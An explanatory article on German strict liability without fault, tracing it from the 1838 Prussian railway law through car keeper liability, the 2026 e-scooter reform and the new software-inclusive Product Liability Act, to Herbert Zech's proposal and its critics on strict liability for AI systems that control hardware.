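# German hazard-based strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung) and its proposed use for high-risk AI

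## How liability without fault works in German law

Under Gefährdungshaftung, or hazard-based strict liability, German private law makes whoever runs a lawful but dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, even if they were not careless. In the most familiar example, the person who keeps a car owes compensation for an accident even if nobody drove badly. Since 2019 German lawyers and the European Parliament have proposed applying the same rule to high-risk AI systems, which a law places in a stricter class because of the harm they could do. The rule is attractive because someone hurt by such a system may be unable to show that anyone made a mistake. But liability without fault is an exception in German law, and for almost two centuries legislatures have introduced it one hazard at a time.

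### The default rule

The ordinary rule is § 823(1) of the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB), in force since 1900. A person who intentionally or negligently injures another's life, body, health, freedom, property or a comparable right, and does so unlawfully, must compensate the other for the resulting damage. A claim therefore requires an injury to one of these interests, a breach of duty, fault, and a causal link from the breach to the injury and the loss. Someone who has only lost money, with no injury to a person or a thing, cannot recover that loss under § 823(1).

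The breach is obvious when one person hits another, but less so when harm comes indirectly, through a danger someone created earlier. In such cases, the courts ask whether that person broke a duty of care (Verkehrspflicht), which is a court-made duty to take reasonable precautions against a danger one has created. A shopkeeper, for instance, has to clear ice from the entrance but does not have to guarantee that no customer ever slips. If a customer slips and breaks a leg even though the shopkeeper did everything reasonable, the customer bears the cost.

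Normally the victim has to prove all of this. That is manageable when the facts are easy to observe, but much less so when they concern the inner workings of someone else's business or machine.

### The price of permission

In *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien*, the private-law scholar Herbert Zech (2013) distinguishes fault-based liability from Gefährdungshaftung by the act that triggers each. Fault-based liability arises when the law disapproves of the act that did the harm. Gefährdungshaftung arises from the permitted act of creating an abstract danger, which is a type of situation that leads to injury with some probability. People may defend themselves against a particular injury, such as being run over by a car, but they cannot demand that their neighbours stop driving. In return for the permission to drive, those responsible for the car must compensate the people it injures.

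The legislature has already decided that cars as a type are dangerous enough to justify strict liability, so a court need not find that the particular car posed any minimum level of risk.

The history starts with railways. Prussia's railway law of November 1838 made railway companies liable for damage arising from carriage on the line, both to passengers and goods and to outsiders. A company could escape only by proving that the victim was at fault or that an unavoidable outside event had caused the harm, and the law expressly ruled out pleading the dangerous nature of the railway itself as such an event. Later legislatures repeated the pattern for other technologies:

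| Hazard | First statute | Provision today |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1838 (Prussia), 1871 (German Empire) | § 1 Liability Act (HaftPflG) |
| Motor vehicles | 1909 | § 7 Road Traffic Act (StVG) |
| Aircraft | 1922 | § 33 Air Traffic Act (LuftVG) |
| Water pollution | 1957 | § 89 Water Resources Act (WHG) |
| Nuclear plants | 1959 | § 25 Atomic Energy Act (AtG), with the Paris Convention |
| Medicines | 1976 | § 84 Medicinal Products Act (AMG) |
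| Genetic engineering | 1990 | § 32 Genetic Engineering Act (GenTG) |
| Environmental installations | 1990 | § 1 Environmental Liability Act (UmweltHG) |

The Civil Code itself adds the keeper of a pet, who is liable without fault under § 833.

Zech divides the technological hazards into an older and a newer group. The older rules, on railways, cars and aircraft, covered technologies whose dangers people already knew when the rules came in. (This fits the imperial act of 1871 better than the Prussian one, which came within weeks of the opening of Prussia's first railway line.) The newer rules are also meant to cover development risks, dangers that nobody could have discovered with the science and technology of the time. Their model is the liability for medicines, which parliament introduced after the thalidomide (Contergan) disaster. The two statutes of 1990 arose partly from doubts about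 whether scientists could reliably recognise the risks. So German law does not in principle rule out strict liability for a technology that its own makers do not fully understand, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they propose it for AI.

### The car keeper's liability, step by step

Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG) is the strict liability provision that most Germans are likely to encounter and that proposals for AI most often draw on. Magnus (2020) traces the Act back to a statute of 3 May 1909. The Act defines a motor vehicle as a land vehicle that moves by machine power and does not run on rails (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909).

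The person liable is the vehicle's keeper (Halter), who is not necessarily its owner. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, confirmed in 2007 that the keeper is whoever uses the vehicle for their own account and has the control over it that such use requires. Someone who leases a car for several years is usually its keeper, although the leasing company owns it. A firm that rents out vehicles by the hour remains their keeper. If a thief takes the car, the thief is liable in the keeper's place, unless the keeper's carelessness made the theft possible.

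The harm must also arise "in the operation" of the vehicle. The court requires a close connection in place and time between the accident and a particular operating process or piece of equipment of the vehicle. The vehicle does not have to be moving. In a judgment that the University of Texas publishes in English, the court treated a car standing on the autobahn as being in operation, since a stationary car there can endanger others even more than a moving one. The case law has become quite fine-grained. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), the federal government's bill on e-scooters, contains a recent summary:

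- If a vehicle catches fire by itself, for example through a short circuit in the battery, the keeper is liable, even if the vehicle was parked at the time.
- If an arsonist sets fire to a parked vehicle, the keeper is not liable, because the arsonist has misused the vehicle for a purpose of their own.
- If a battery burns or explodes after someone has taken it out of the vehicle, the keeper is not liable either.
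- If bad weather leads to an accident with a parked vehicle, the keeper can be liable.

In a strict liability claim over a car accident, the court only has to decide whether the harm came from a danger typical of motor vehicles, not whether anyone acted wrongly. The court can usually answer that question because there is more than a century of car accidents to compare.

Strict liability under § 7(1) (in English in juris' *Road Traffic Act*) covers death, injury to body or health, and damage to property. It does not cover purely financial loss, and neither does § 823(1). A teaching outline from the Universität Augsburg lists the recoverable items as repair costs, lost resale value, a hire car, and experts' and lawyers' fees; an injured person can also claim for pain and suffering. According to the same outline, § 8 exempts the keeper from strict liability to the driver and anyone else helping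 to operate the vehicle and, as a rule, for goods that the vehicle was carrying. A further exception applies to vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h, and parliament changed this exception in 2026.

The keeper can avoid liability by proving force majeure, but this defence is narrow. *StVG-Schema* (Bezzenberger 2007) defines force majeure as an event that is completely foreign to the operation of the vehicle and that human insight and experience could neither foresee nor prevent. A lightning strike might qualify. A burst tyre or a failed brake does not, however well the keeper maintained the car, because the failure comes from the vehicle itself. Until 2002, a keeper only had to show that even an ideally careful driver could not have avoided the accident. Parliament then limited that defence to accidents between motor vehicles, so a keeper can no longer use it against a pedestrian or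 a cyclist.

Victims who were careless themselves receive less compensation, and in serious cases none. A pedestrian who walks into the road against a red light will lose a large part of the claim. The main exception is for children under ten, whose carelessness in motor traffic does not reduce their claims. When two cars collide, the court divides the loss by how much each side contributed. The danger of operating a car can itself count as a contribution, so a driver who did nothing wrong may still bear a share.

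### Caps and compulsory insurance

Under § 12, the keeper's strict liability is generally limited to €5 million for personal injury and €1 million for property damage. According to a guide on the Swiss government site regress.admin.ch (2013), the personal injury limit applies per event, however many people are hurt, and is higher for dangerous goods and for commercial passenger transport with more than eight casualties. A victim with a larger loss can still claim the rest under § 823, but must prove fault.

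The cap offsets the fact that a keeper may have to pay without having done anything wrong. Unlimited liability would be harsh in those cases. A known maximum also lets an insurer work out a premium.

Strict liability is of little use to a victim if the keeper has no money, so every keeper of an ordinary motor vehicle must carry liability insurance. The definition of a vehicle in the Compulsory Insurance Act, in the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, starts at speeds just above 6 km/h, although the Act exempts some slow work machines. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the policy protects the driver and the owner as well as the keeper. The victim can sue the insurer directly. If the vehicle is uninsured or cannot be identified, the victim can claim from a compensation fund.

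The driver is also liable, but under Section 18 this liability rests on a rebuttable presumption of fault, which means the court assumes the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The keeper remains liable even if the driver proves this. In practice, most claims end up with the same insurer either way.

### Why each hazard needs its own statute

German law has no general rule that whoever creates a special danger is liable without fault. Strict liability applies only to hazards that the legislature has named in a statute. The courts do not extend these statutes to other hazards by analogy, because they treat fault-based liability under § 823 BGB as the rule and strict liability as an exception for parliament to make.

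German courts have refused to extend strict liability to hazards that no statute covers. The classic example dates from 1908, when a storm tore one of Count Zeppelin's airships from its moorings at Echterdingen, near Stuttgart, and a spectator was among the injured. Strict-liability statutes already covered railways and soon covered cars, and an airship in a storm was hardly less dangerous than either. But in 1912 the Imperial Court (Reichsgericht) refused to extend those rules to aircraft. Parliament passed a strict-liability statute for aircraft ten years later. In 1970 the Federal Court of Justice likewise refused to impose strict liability for a malfunctioning traffic light, a simple automatic device that was directing people into danger, because no statute provided for it.

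Listing the activities that carry strict liability lets firms know in advance whether they are covered, but it can leave people harmed by new technologies without a strict liability claim. As Zech points out, the existing statutes cover unknown risks only where these come from a source of danger already on the list, so new technologies such as AI can fall outside them. A self-driving car comes under § 7 because it is a car, but no comparable provision covers a program that recommends the wrong dose for a hospital patient, and courts cannot extend strict liability to it without new legislation.

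### Adding a hazard: e-scooters in 2026

Parliament occasionally adds to the list. In 2002 it made trailer keepers strictly liable in their own right, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Anhängern und Gespannen* (2020). The latest case is the e-scooter.

Germany allowed e-scooters on public roads in June 2019. Since their top speed is 20 km/h, they fell under the old exception for slow vehicles, and a person hurt by one had to prove fault under § 823. Victims of accidents with rental scooters often could not do so, because the insurance plate identifies the keeper, which is the rental firm, but not the rider, and the firm is rarely at fault for what a rider does. Suing the insurer did not help, because the victim still had to prove the rider's fault. Fault was even harder to prove when somebody tripped over a scooter lying on the pavement.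 A victim who knew the last rider's name could still seldom rule out that a passer-by or the wind had knocked it over.

To support its bill, the federal government cited a rise in insured scooters from 180,000 in 2020 to 990,000 in 2023, and in third-party claims settled by insurers from 1,150 to 5,000. Settled claims per thousand scooters fell from about 6.4 to about 5.1, so the figures do not show that each scooter was becoming more dangerous. But many victims went without compensation. Insurers had not settled about 1,500 of the 6,465 accidents in 2023 for which a scooter or similar vehicle was mainly responsible. By the government's figures, rental scooters made up about a fifth of the fleet and caused about 40 percent of the harm to third parties. The government argued that rental firms take most of the profit from the rental fleets, so they should carry the risk and take accident costs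 into account when deciding how many scooters to put on the street. It expected premiums, then €25 to €35 a year for private keepers, to go up by a few euros at most.

A road-safety law congress recommended in 2022 that strict liability should cover all slow vehicles except motorised wheelchairs. The government's bill exempted wheelchairs for reasons of social policy, but it also exempted farm and construction vehicles because the available accident numbers, which cover farm tractors, were not rising. Weidel and Chrupalla (2026), for the AfD parliamentary group, wanted to narrow the bill to commercially rented scooters. The legal affairs committee of the Bundestag recommended the government's text with the votes of the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Left, against the AfD.

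The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 9 July 2026, according to its official record, *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, let it pass on 25 September, as Hesse (2026) reported in *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter*. The new rule takes effect on the first day of the quarter after promulgation, which is 1 January 2027 if the law is promulgated in the last quarter of 2026. Accidents that happen before then remain under the old law.

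This vote came seven years after e-scooters became legal, although they were an easy case. A regulation already defined them and their keepers had to insure them, so the drafters only needed to insert a short phrase into § 8. For AI, parliament would first have to decide what the hazard is, who counts as running it, which harms qualify and how much cover an insurer could offer.

Under Gefährdungshaftung, a person who operates something hazardous is liable for the harm it causes. The keeper of a car must therefore compensate a pedestrian it injures, even if the car has no defect. The manufacturer owes the pedestrian nothing in that case, because product liability, the subject of the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), requires a defect.

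## How German vehicle and product liability apply to AI

The keeper's liability under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) also covers self-driving cars, but most other AI systems have no keeper in this sense. If one of them injures somebody, the victim must either prove that a person was careless or rely on product liability, which parliament rewrote in 2026 to include software.

### When software drives the car

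The keeper's liability under § 7 does not depend on who or what was steering. A software error at a junction is a failure of the vehicle itself, like a failed brake, so the keeper cannot plead force majeure. When parliament legalised automated driving, it therefore left the keeper's liability in place and mainly regulated what people still have to do while the software drives.

It did this in two steps. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains them using the levels of the engineering association SAE International. At Level 3, the system drives in certain situations and the driver can stop watching the road, but has to take over when the system requests it, usually with a few seconds' warning. At Level 4, the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, so the vehicle doesn't need a driver.

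The 2017 amendment dealt with Level 3. While the system drives, the driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. Under § 1b, in the text published by Haufe, the driver must take over when the system requests it or when the conditions for using it obviously no longer exist. The car must record when control passes between driver and system, and the keeper must arrange for anyone with a claim from an accident to get the data they need. Parliament also doubled the caps on the keeper's strict liability for accidents that the automated function causes, to €10 million for personal injury and €2 million for property damage.

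By 2021 the German government wanted to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation, as it explained in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. The resulting amendment allows Level 4 vehicles in operating areas that an authority has approved, and the same higher liability caps apply to them. Instead of a driver, such a vehicle has a technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht), a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The keeper must provide this supervision, maintain the vehicle's systems and insure both their own liability and the supervisor's.

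These changes matter most for the driver. Whoever switches on a Level 3 system still counts as the driver, and under § 18 the court still presumes that they were at fault. But the driver can now rebut the presumption by showing that the system was in control, that the law allowed them to look away and that nothing prompted them to take over. At Level 4 there is no driver to sue, and the technical supervisor is liable only for proven fault under § 823 BGB. The Bundesrat wanted to bring supervisors into the liability rules of the StVG, but the amendment left them out. This makes little difference to most victims as long as the keeper and the keeper's insurer still have to pay.

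Few people have had to rely on these rules. According to the Bundestag's researchers, neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached the German market in significant numbers by May 2026. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for Level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them, because the systems were expensive and few customers wanted them. Some German manufacturers planned to launch Level 4 robotaxis later that year.

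### Who should pay in the end

In January 2023 the German traffic-law congress, the Verkehrsgerichtstag, considered whether self-driving cars need a different liability rule. It recommended leaving the keeper's liability unchanged (Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/Haftung beim autonomen Fahren*, 2023). The rule applies regardless of the technology involved and gives victims a simple claim against the keeper and the insurer. The congress expected product defects to replace driving errors as the main cause of accidents, so motor insurers would increasingly use product liability to recover from manufacturers what they had paid to victims.

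The congress would consider moving liability from keepers to manufacturers only in the distant future, once autonomous vehicles are the norm and accidents are so rare that the danger of a car no longer justifies keeper liability. Even then, it said, a claim against the manufacturer must be no harder for the victim than a claim against the keeper is today. Product liability does not meet this condition as long as the victim has to prove a defect.

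Gerhard Wagner, a private-law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, supports the same shift for a different reason. In a summary of his talk, published by the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag before the congress, he argued that liability should follow control. Because manufacturers keep control of digital products even after the sale, he argued, their strict liability should replace that of vehicle keepers in the long run. He too would keep the present system during the transition, because it lets victims bring their whole claim in one place. But he thought it essential that insurers use their recourse against manufacturers, who would otherwise have too little incentive to build safer cars.

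The two arguments can lead to different results. If keeper liability is justified by the danger of the car, it should end when cars become safe enough, whoever controls them. If it is justified by control, a manufacturer that updates and monitors its cars should arguably bear the cost now, while accidents are still common. Recourse against the manufacturer is a workable compromise only if the insurer can win its claim. Otherwise, the manufacturer bears the cost of bad software only indirectly, for example when insurers charge more for models with many claims.

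### The Product Liability Act of 1989

The old Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz, ProdHaftG) of 15 December 1989 implemented an EU directive of 1985. It makes a manufacturer liable if a defect in its product injures someone or damages private property. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault.

A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. Product liability is therefore much weaker for victims than keeper liability, because an accident does not prove a defect. Even very good driving software will sometimes cause a collision. To decide whether the software was defective, a court needs a standard of comparison, and the 1989 Act does not settle whether that should be a careful human driver, the best competing software or something else. The choice of standard could decide the case, because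 software might cause far fewer accidents than people do overall and still fail in a situation that almost any person would have handled.

Three other features of the Act made it hard to apply to AI. First, it defined products as movable things and electricity. Software built into a car was part of the car, but lawyers disagreed about programs that people download or use over the internet. Second, the product had to be defective when the manufacturer put it on the market, so a fault introduced by a later update was hard to bring under the Act. The manufacturer could still be liable under § 823 BGB for failing to monitor its products. Third, victims had to prove what was wrong inside a system that only the manufacturer could access.

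The Act also has a defence for development risks. It depends on the state of science and technology when the product went on the market, so the manufacturer's own ignorance of the defect is not enough.

This defence probably protects fewer makers of unpredictable AI than one might expect. In a 2009 judgment about side airbags that had gone off without a crash, the Federal Court of Justice held that the defence requires the general risk of the chosen design, not just the specific fault that caused the harm, to have been undiscoverable. Nobody may be able to predict that an image-recognition system will mistake one particular reflection for an open road, but engineers know that such systems make errors of this kind. On the court's reasoning, a manufacturer could not rely on the defence merely because the specific error was unforeseeable. Much depends on how broadly a court describes the known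 risk, and the defence could succeed for a new kind of failure.

### What changes on 9 December 2026

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 requires member states to have new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirms that parliament passed the new Act that week. It replaces the 1989 Act and, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. The legal affairs committee made a recommendation before the vote, so the wording of individual provisions may differ from the government's February bill.

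In that bill, the Bundesregierung settled the dispute over whether software is a product by including it, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. The manufacturer of an AI system can therefore be liable even if the system is not part of a physical object. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product without the manufacturer's consent and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified product.

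Under the bill, a court also judges the product as of the time it leaves the manufacturer's control, even if that is after the sale. The ability to supply software updates counts as control. A carmaker, for example, can thus be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one that safety required, even if the software was fine when the car left the factory. When assessing a defect, the court must also consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning after the sale.

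Victims get help with evidence too. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. Under § 20 the court then presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not obey the disclosure order.
- The claimant proves that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
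- The claimant proves that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if the harm is typical of that defect. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. This second rule will probably be the most important one for AI, though the courts still have to work out when difficulty is excessive and how a claimant can show that a defect is likely in a system nobody can fully explain.

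The bill keeps the development-risk defence in § 9. The Directive allows member states to remove the defence within limits, and German law already does so for some products of genetic engineering, but the government did not propose this for AI. The bill does narrow the defence by basing it on the state of knowledge when the product left the manufacturer's control. If a carmaker can still update a car on the day of the accident, it cannot rely on the defect having been undiscoverable when it sold the car three years earlier.

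The new rules also remove the €85 million limit on a manufacturer's total liability for personal injuries and the share of property damage that victims had to bear themselves, and they add compensation for the loss of private data. But only natural persons can claim, and the Act still does not cover damage to things used solely for work. An insurer that has paid for a wrecked delivery van may therefore still need to prove fault to recover the money from a carmaker. The traffic-law congress had recommended including both businesses and their property.

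Under the bill's transitional rule, the 1989 Act continues to apply to every product that went on the market or into service by 8 December 2026, even if the accident happens years later. The bill has no separate provision for a car from before that date whose manufacturer later replaces most of its software.

### One accident, three claims

In a hypothetical case, a transport company buys a new Level 4 car in 2027 and runs it without a driver in an approved area. While turning right, the car hits a cyclist. Her treatment costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering come to €80,000. She was riding without lights at dusk, and the court puts her share of the blame at 25 percent.

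She has three possible claims:

| Against | What she must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A careless person, under § 823 BGB | Injury, breach of duty, fault, causation and loss | Perhaps nobody was careless |
| The keeper, under § 7 StVG | That the car's operation caused her injury and loss | Only force majeure, which does not apply here |
| The manufacturer, under the new ProdHaftG | Injury, defect, causation and loss, with help from disclosure and presumptions | The software may not have been defective, or the development-risk defence may apply |

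The injured person would most obviously accuse the technical supervisor of negligence. But if the car never signalled a problem, the supervisor probably had no reason to intervene. The injured person could also look for mistakes by the transport company or the engineers who built the software, but would have to prove those too.

Her claim against the keeper is easy by comparison. The car was driving on a public road and hit her, so the accident happened in its operation. Her own carelessness reduces the compensation by a quarter:

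€80,000 × (1 − 0.25) = €60,000

This is far below the cap, and she can demand the money directly from the keeper's insurer. She does not need to find out why the car failed to stop.

If she can prove a defect, the manufacturer also owes her €60,000, because her own carelessness reduces her damages in the same way. The keeper and the manufacturer are jointly liable, so she may claim the full €60,000 from either of them, but no more in total. In practice she will claim from the insurer.

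The insurer can then seek recourse. In its bill, the government expects motor insurers to continue settling road accidents and, where appropriate, to recover the money from the vehicle's manufacturer or from the provider of a connected service, such as navigation data. How much they recover depends mainly on who predominantly caused the harm. If a software defect was the only real cause, the manufacturer may have to refund all €60,000. If the transport company also failed to clean the sensors and the court puts its share at one third, the insurer gets back €40,000. The cyclist's claim against the manufacturer passes to the insurer to the extent of this recourse, so the insurer should be able to use the rules on disclosure and presumptions too.

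If the insurer cannot prove a defect, or the manufacturer successfully raises the development-risk defence, the insurer bears the whole €60,000 and will pass the cost on through premiums. The cyclist keeps her compensation whether or not the insurer recovers anything from the manufacturer. Keeper liability therefore already covers failures that nobody could have discovered, but only those in cars.

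### The same accident with a delivery robot

In a variation of this case, the car is replaced by a small delivery robot that travels on the pavement at up to 6 km/h. The robot rolls off the kerb into the cycle lane, and the cyclist falls while trying to avoid it. Her loss and her share of the blame are the same as before.

The robot is a motor vehicle under the StVG, but it is slow enough for the exemption in § 8. According to the Bundesregierung's e-scooter bill, even before 2026 this exemption did not cover vehicles with an autonomous driving function while they were driving autonomously. A slow driverless shuttle bus is therefore subject to strict liability if it meets the definition in § 1d, which requires certain technical equipment and the ability to drive itself within a defined operating area.

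It is unsettled whether pavement robots can meet that definition. Starship Technologies argues in its *Entwurf eines Memos für eine Verordnung zum skalierten Betrieb von Lieferrobotern* that they can. The company, which wants to bring its robots to Germany on a large scale, acknowledges that no higher court seems to have issued a relevant ruling. It prefers this classification because the transport ministry could then regulate the robots without a new statute. As a side effect, the exception in § 8 would apply and the robots' keepers would become strictly liable. In the example, the robot lacks the required equipment and runs under an individual exemption, so it falls outside § 1d.

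The cyclist cannot claim under the new e-scooter provision, because it covers small vehicles built to carry a rider. The other strict liability statutes do not apply either. The Liability Act covers railways, power lines and energy plants, but not devices that run on electricity, and the remaining rules concern different dangers.

The cyclist therefore has no claim against the keeper, the only claim that required neither fault nor a defect. At 6 km/h the robot also falls below the threshold for compulsory motor insurance, so she cannot count on a motor insurer to pay her first and seek reimbursement from the manufacturer later. She has to pursue the manufacturer herself. If she proves a defect, the manufacturer owes her €60,000. If the robot was as safe as people could expect and its operator was careful, she gets nothing, although her injuries are the same as in the accident with the car.

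In 2015, the justice ministers of the German states set up a working group on digital law, which looked into such cases before the congress met. Eva Lux of the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia summarised its findings for the congress. The group saw no need for a new, general strict liability for the manufacturers and operators of all autonomous systems.

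## Herbert Zech's proposal and the objections to it

Herbert Zech wants parliament to add certain AI systems to the list of hazards subject to strict liability. He proposed this in an opinion commissioned by the Juristentag, the German lawyers' congress, which votes on recommendations for law reform. The opinion was written for the 73rd congress, which was planned for Hamburg in September 2020 but met in Bonn in September 2022 because of the pandemic. The 112-page opinion came out in 2020, though some references give 2019, in the collected opinions by Zech, Steinmeyer and colleagues.

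### Robots, learning and networks

Zech starts from three technical developments that create new risks or shift control over old ones.

The first is robotics. In a robot, the program's output goes straight to motors or other hardware, so the program can injure somebody without any human act in between, whereas a conventional program gives information to a person, who decides what to do with it.

The second is learning. Programmers cannot anticipate every situation a car may encounter in traffic, so they let the system derive its rules from data. This shifts some control over its behaviour from the programmers to whoever trains it. It also makes it harder to predict what the system will do and harder to explain afterwards why it did it, which Zech (2020) treats as separate difficulties in *Risiken digitaler Systeme*.

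The third is networking. A self-driving car that relies on data from other vehicles may swerve because one of them sent a wrong position, or because an attacker tampered with the signal. With so many contributors, the victim may never find out whose data led to the accident.

*Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), by the justice ministers' working group „Digitaler Neustart“, summarises the resulting proposal. Strict liability would apply to digital systems that directly control hardware and that learn, are networked, or both. This excludes much of what people now call AI. The proposal would cover a program that gives a patient an overdose through an infusion pump it controls, but not the same program if it recommended that dose to a doctor who followed the recommendation. A court could apply this test fairly easily, but it treats the two cases differently even though the patient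 receives the same overdose.

### Three stages, and who would pay

In *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, Zech proposes a staged approach. In the short term, courts can adapt duties of care and the rules on proof, for instance by requiring manufacturers to select training data carefully. In the medium term, parliament should consider strict liability for certain clearly defined digital systems. In the long term, once nobody can avoid such systems in everyday life, he would discuss accident insurance for harm from AI.

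Zech does not want to leave the matter to the courts permanently. If judges set the duties of care high enough, fault-based liability comes close to strict liability, but then judges are doing parliament's work, and firms are unsure of their liability until there is enough case law. A court also cannot find anyone at fault for a danger that nobody could have discovered. Zech does not think product liability solves this either, because he regards the requirement of a defect as, in effect, a requirement of fault.

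In *Liability for AI*, Zech (2021) places liability primarily on manufacturers. Operators would be strictly liable only if running digital systems is their main business, as it is for a company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars. Consumers would not be strictly liable, and presumably neither would a hospital that uses a surgical robot, since its main business is treating patients.

This departs from the model of § 7 StVG, under which any private person can be liable as a vehicle keeper. Zech thinks the keeper's liability mainly spreads the cost of accidents and does little to prevent them. For AI, he wants to hold liable the people who can make the system safer, but the owner of a self-driving car can do little beyond deciding whether to use it.

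### Care and activity level

Zech's economic argument depends on the difference between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do (the activity level). Fault-based liability gives people a reason to be careful, while strict liability also gives them a reason to consider whether the activity is worth the accidents it causes.

In an invented example, a firm earns 100 from running an AI system. If it takes no precautions, the expected harm to others is 150. Due care costs 10 and reduces the expected harm to 120. The firm could also develop a safer version, which needs the same care and has an expected harm of 70. The example leaves out the cost of developing it for now.

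| What the firm does | Its result under fault-based liability | Its result under strict liability | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the system carelessly | 100 − 150 = −50 | 100 − 150 = −50 | −50 |
| Runs it with due care | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 10 − 120 = −30 | −30 |
| Runs the safer version with due care | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 10 − 70 = 20 | 20 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under fault-based liability, the firm takes due care and keeps 90. Its victims bear harm of 120, so society loses 30. The firm has no reason to develop the safer version, because it would still keep 90. Under strict liability, the original system loses money, so the firm either stops or develops the safer version and gains 20. Development pays off if it costs less than 20.

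A court could in theory reach the same result under § 823 BGB by holding that running such a system at all is careless. But it would need to know roughly what is in the table, and Zech expects judges to know less about the risks than developers do. Judges also decide after the accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it was. Under strict liability, the firm estimates the risks instead of the court. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) makes a similar point about the limited knowledge of courts. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, would extend strict liability to general-purpose AI, systems that people can use for many tasks. Many of these control no hardware, so Zech's proposal would not cover them.

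The calculation only works if the firm pays for the harm it causes. A company with little capital can collect the 100 and go bankrupt after the first serious accident, so Zech would add compulsory insurance or some other financial security. He also supports caps on liability to keep the risk insurable, although a cap gives the firm less reason to prevent the largest losses.

### Unknown risks and the fear of deterring innovation

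If the firm cannot see a risk either, liability seems unlikely to change its behaviour. Zech takes this objection from an economics textbook by Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott. He replies that ignorance comes in degrees. Developers of a new technology usually know that it may bring new dangers, even if they cannot name them. In the example, a firm that can only narrow the expected harm to between 60 and 180 has good reason to test the system before running thousands of copies.

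This seems right for most failures of learning systems, but not for dangers that nobody could suspect. In those cases, strict liability compensates the victim without making anyone more careful. Compensation alone may justify strict liability, and German law accepts this for medicines, but that justification is separate from the argument about incentives.

The more common worry is that firms will drop useful products. Zech answers that strict liability leaves them free to use a technology if they are willing to pay for the harm it causes. A regulator who knows little about the risks might have to ban the technology. He also expects people to accept new technology more readily if they know they will get compensation.

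The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ is not convinced, at least for manufacturers. Once a manufacturer has sold a system, it no longer decides where and how often people use it. The group therefore thinks the manufacturer could not calculate its liability in advance and might not find an insurer.

Another difficulty is that the example assumes the firm collects all the benefits of its activity. Suppose the original system brings another 50 to people who don't pay for it. Running it with due care is then worth 20 to society, but the firm still faces a loss of 30 and stops. Zech points out that patents help innovators collect more of the benefits they create. Some benefits still go to others, though, and these could be large for something like a rescue robot. A subsidy could make up the difference without leaving victims to bear their own losses.

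### Proving what the system did

Strict liability is most useful to someone who knows what hurt them but not why. Suppose a warehouse robot suddenly swings its arm and breaks a visitor's wrist. Under § 823, she has to show that somebody made a mistake in programming, training or supervising it. Strict liability entitles her to compensation once she shows that the robot broke her wrist, even if no engineer can ever explain the movement.

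Strict liability is much less useful if nobody knows whether the system caused the harm. For example, if a patient has nerve damage after an operation by an autonomous surgical robot, the robot may have cut the nerve, or the damage may be a complication that also occurs when surgeons operate by hand. The patient still has to prove causation. Parliament could add a presumption of causation, as Zech suggests for certain high-risk activities and as the Environmental Liability Act already does for installations that were capable of causing the damage. But that would be an addition to strict liability, and parliament could also add it to fault-based liability.

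The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ uses this point against the whole proposal. It argues that opacity, learning and networking mainly make it harder to find out what happened and do not make a system especially dangerous, so lawmakers should change the rules on proof and leave the basis of liability alone. This is persuasive for opacity, since a harmless program doesn't become dangerous because nobody can explain it. It is less persuasive for learning, because a system that behaves in ways its makers did not foresee may also have accidents they did not guard against. The group would deal with this through duties to program, train and monitor carefully, which again leaves victims to bear any harm that occurs even when everyone has met those duties.

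In a network, even strict liability can create the wrong incentives. A victim can identify the car that hit her, and its manufacturer or operator pays. If the cause was faulty data from another firm, the party that paid can recover the money only by tracing the data. If it can't, the data supplier has no financial reason to improve its data.

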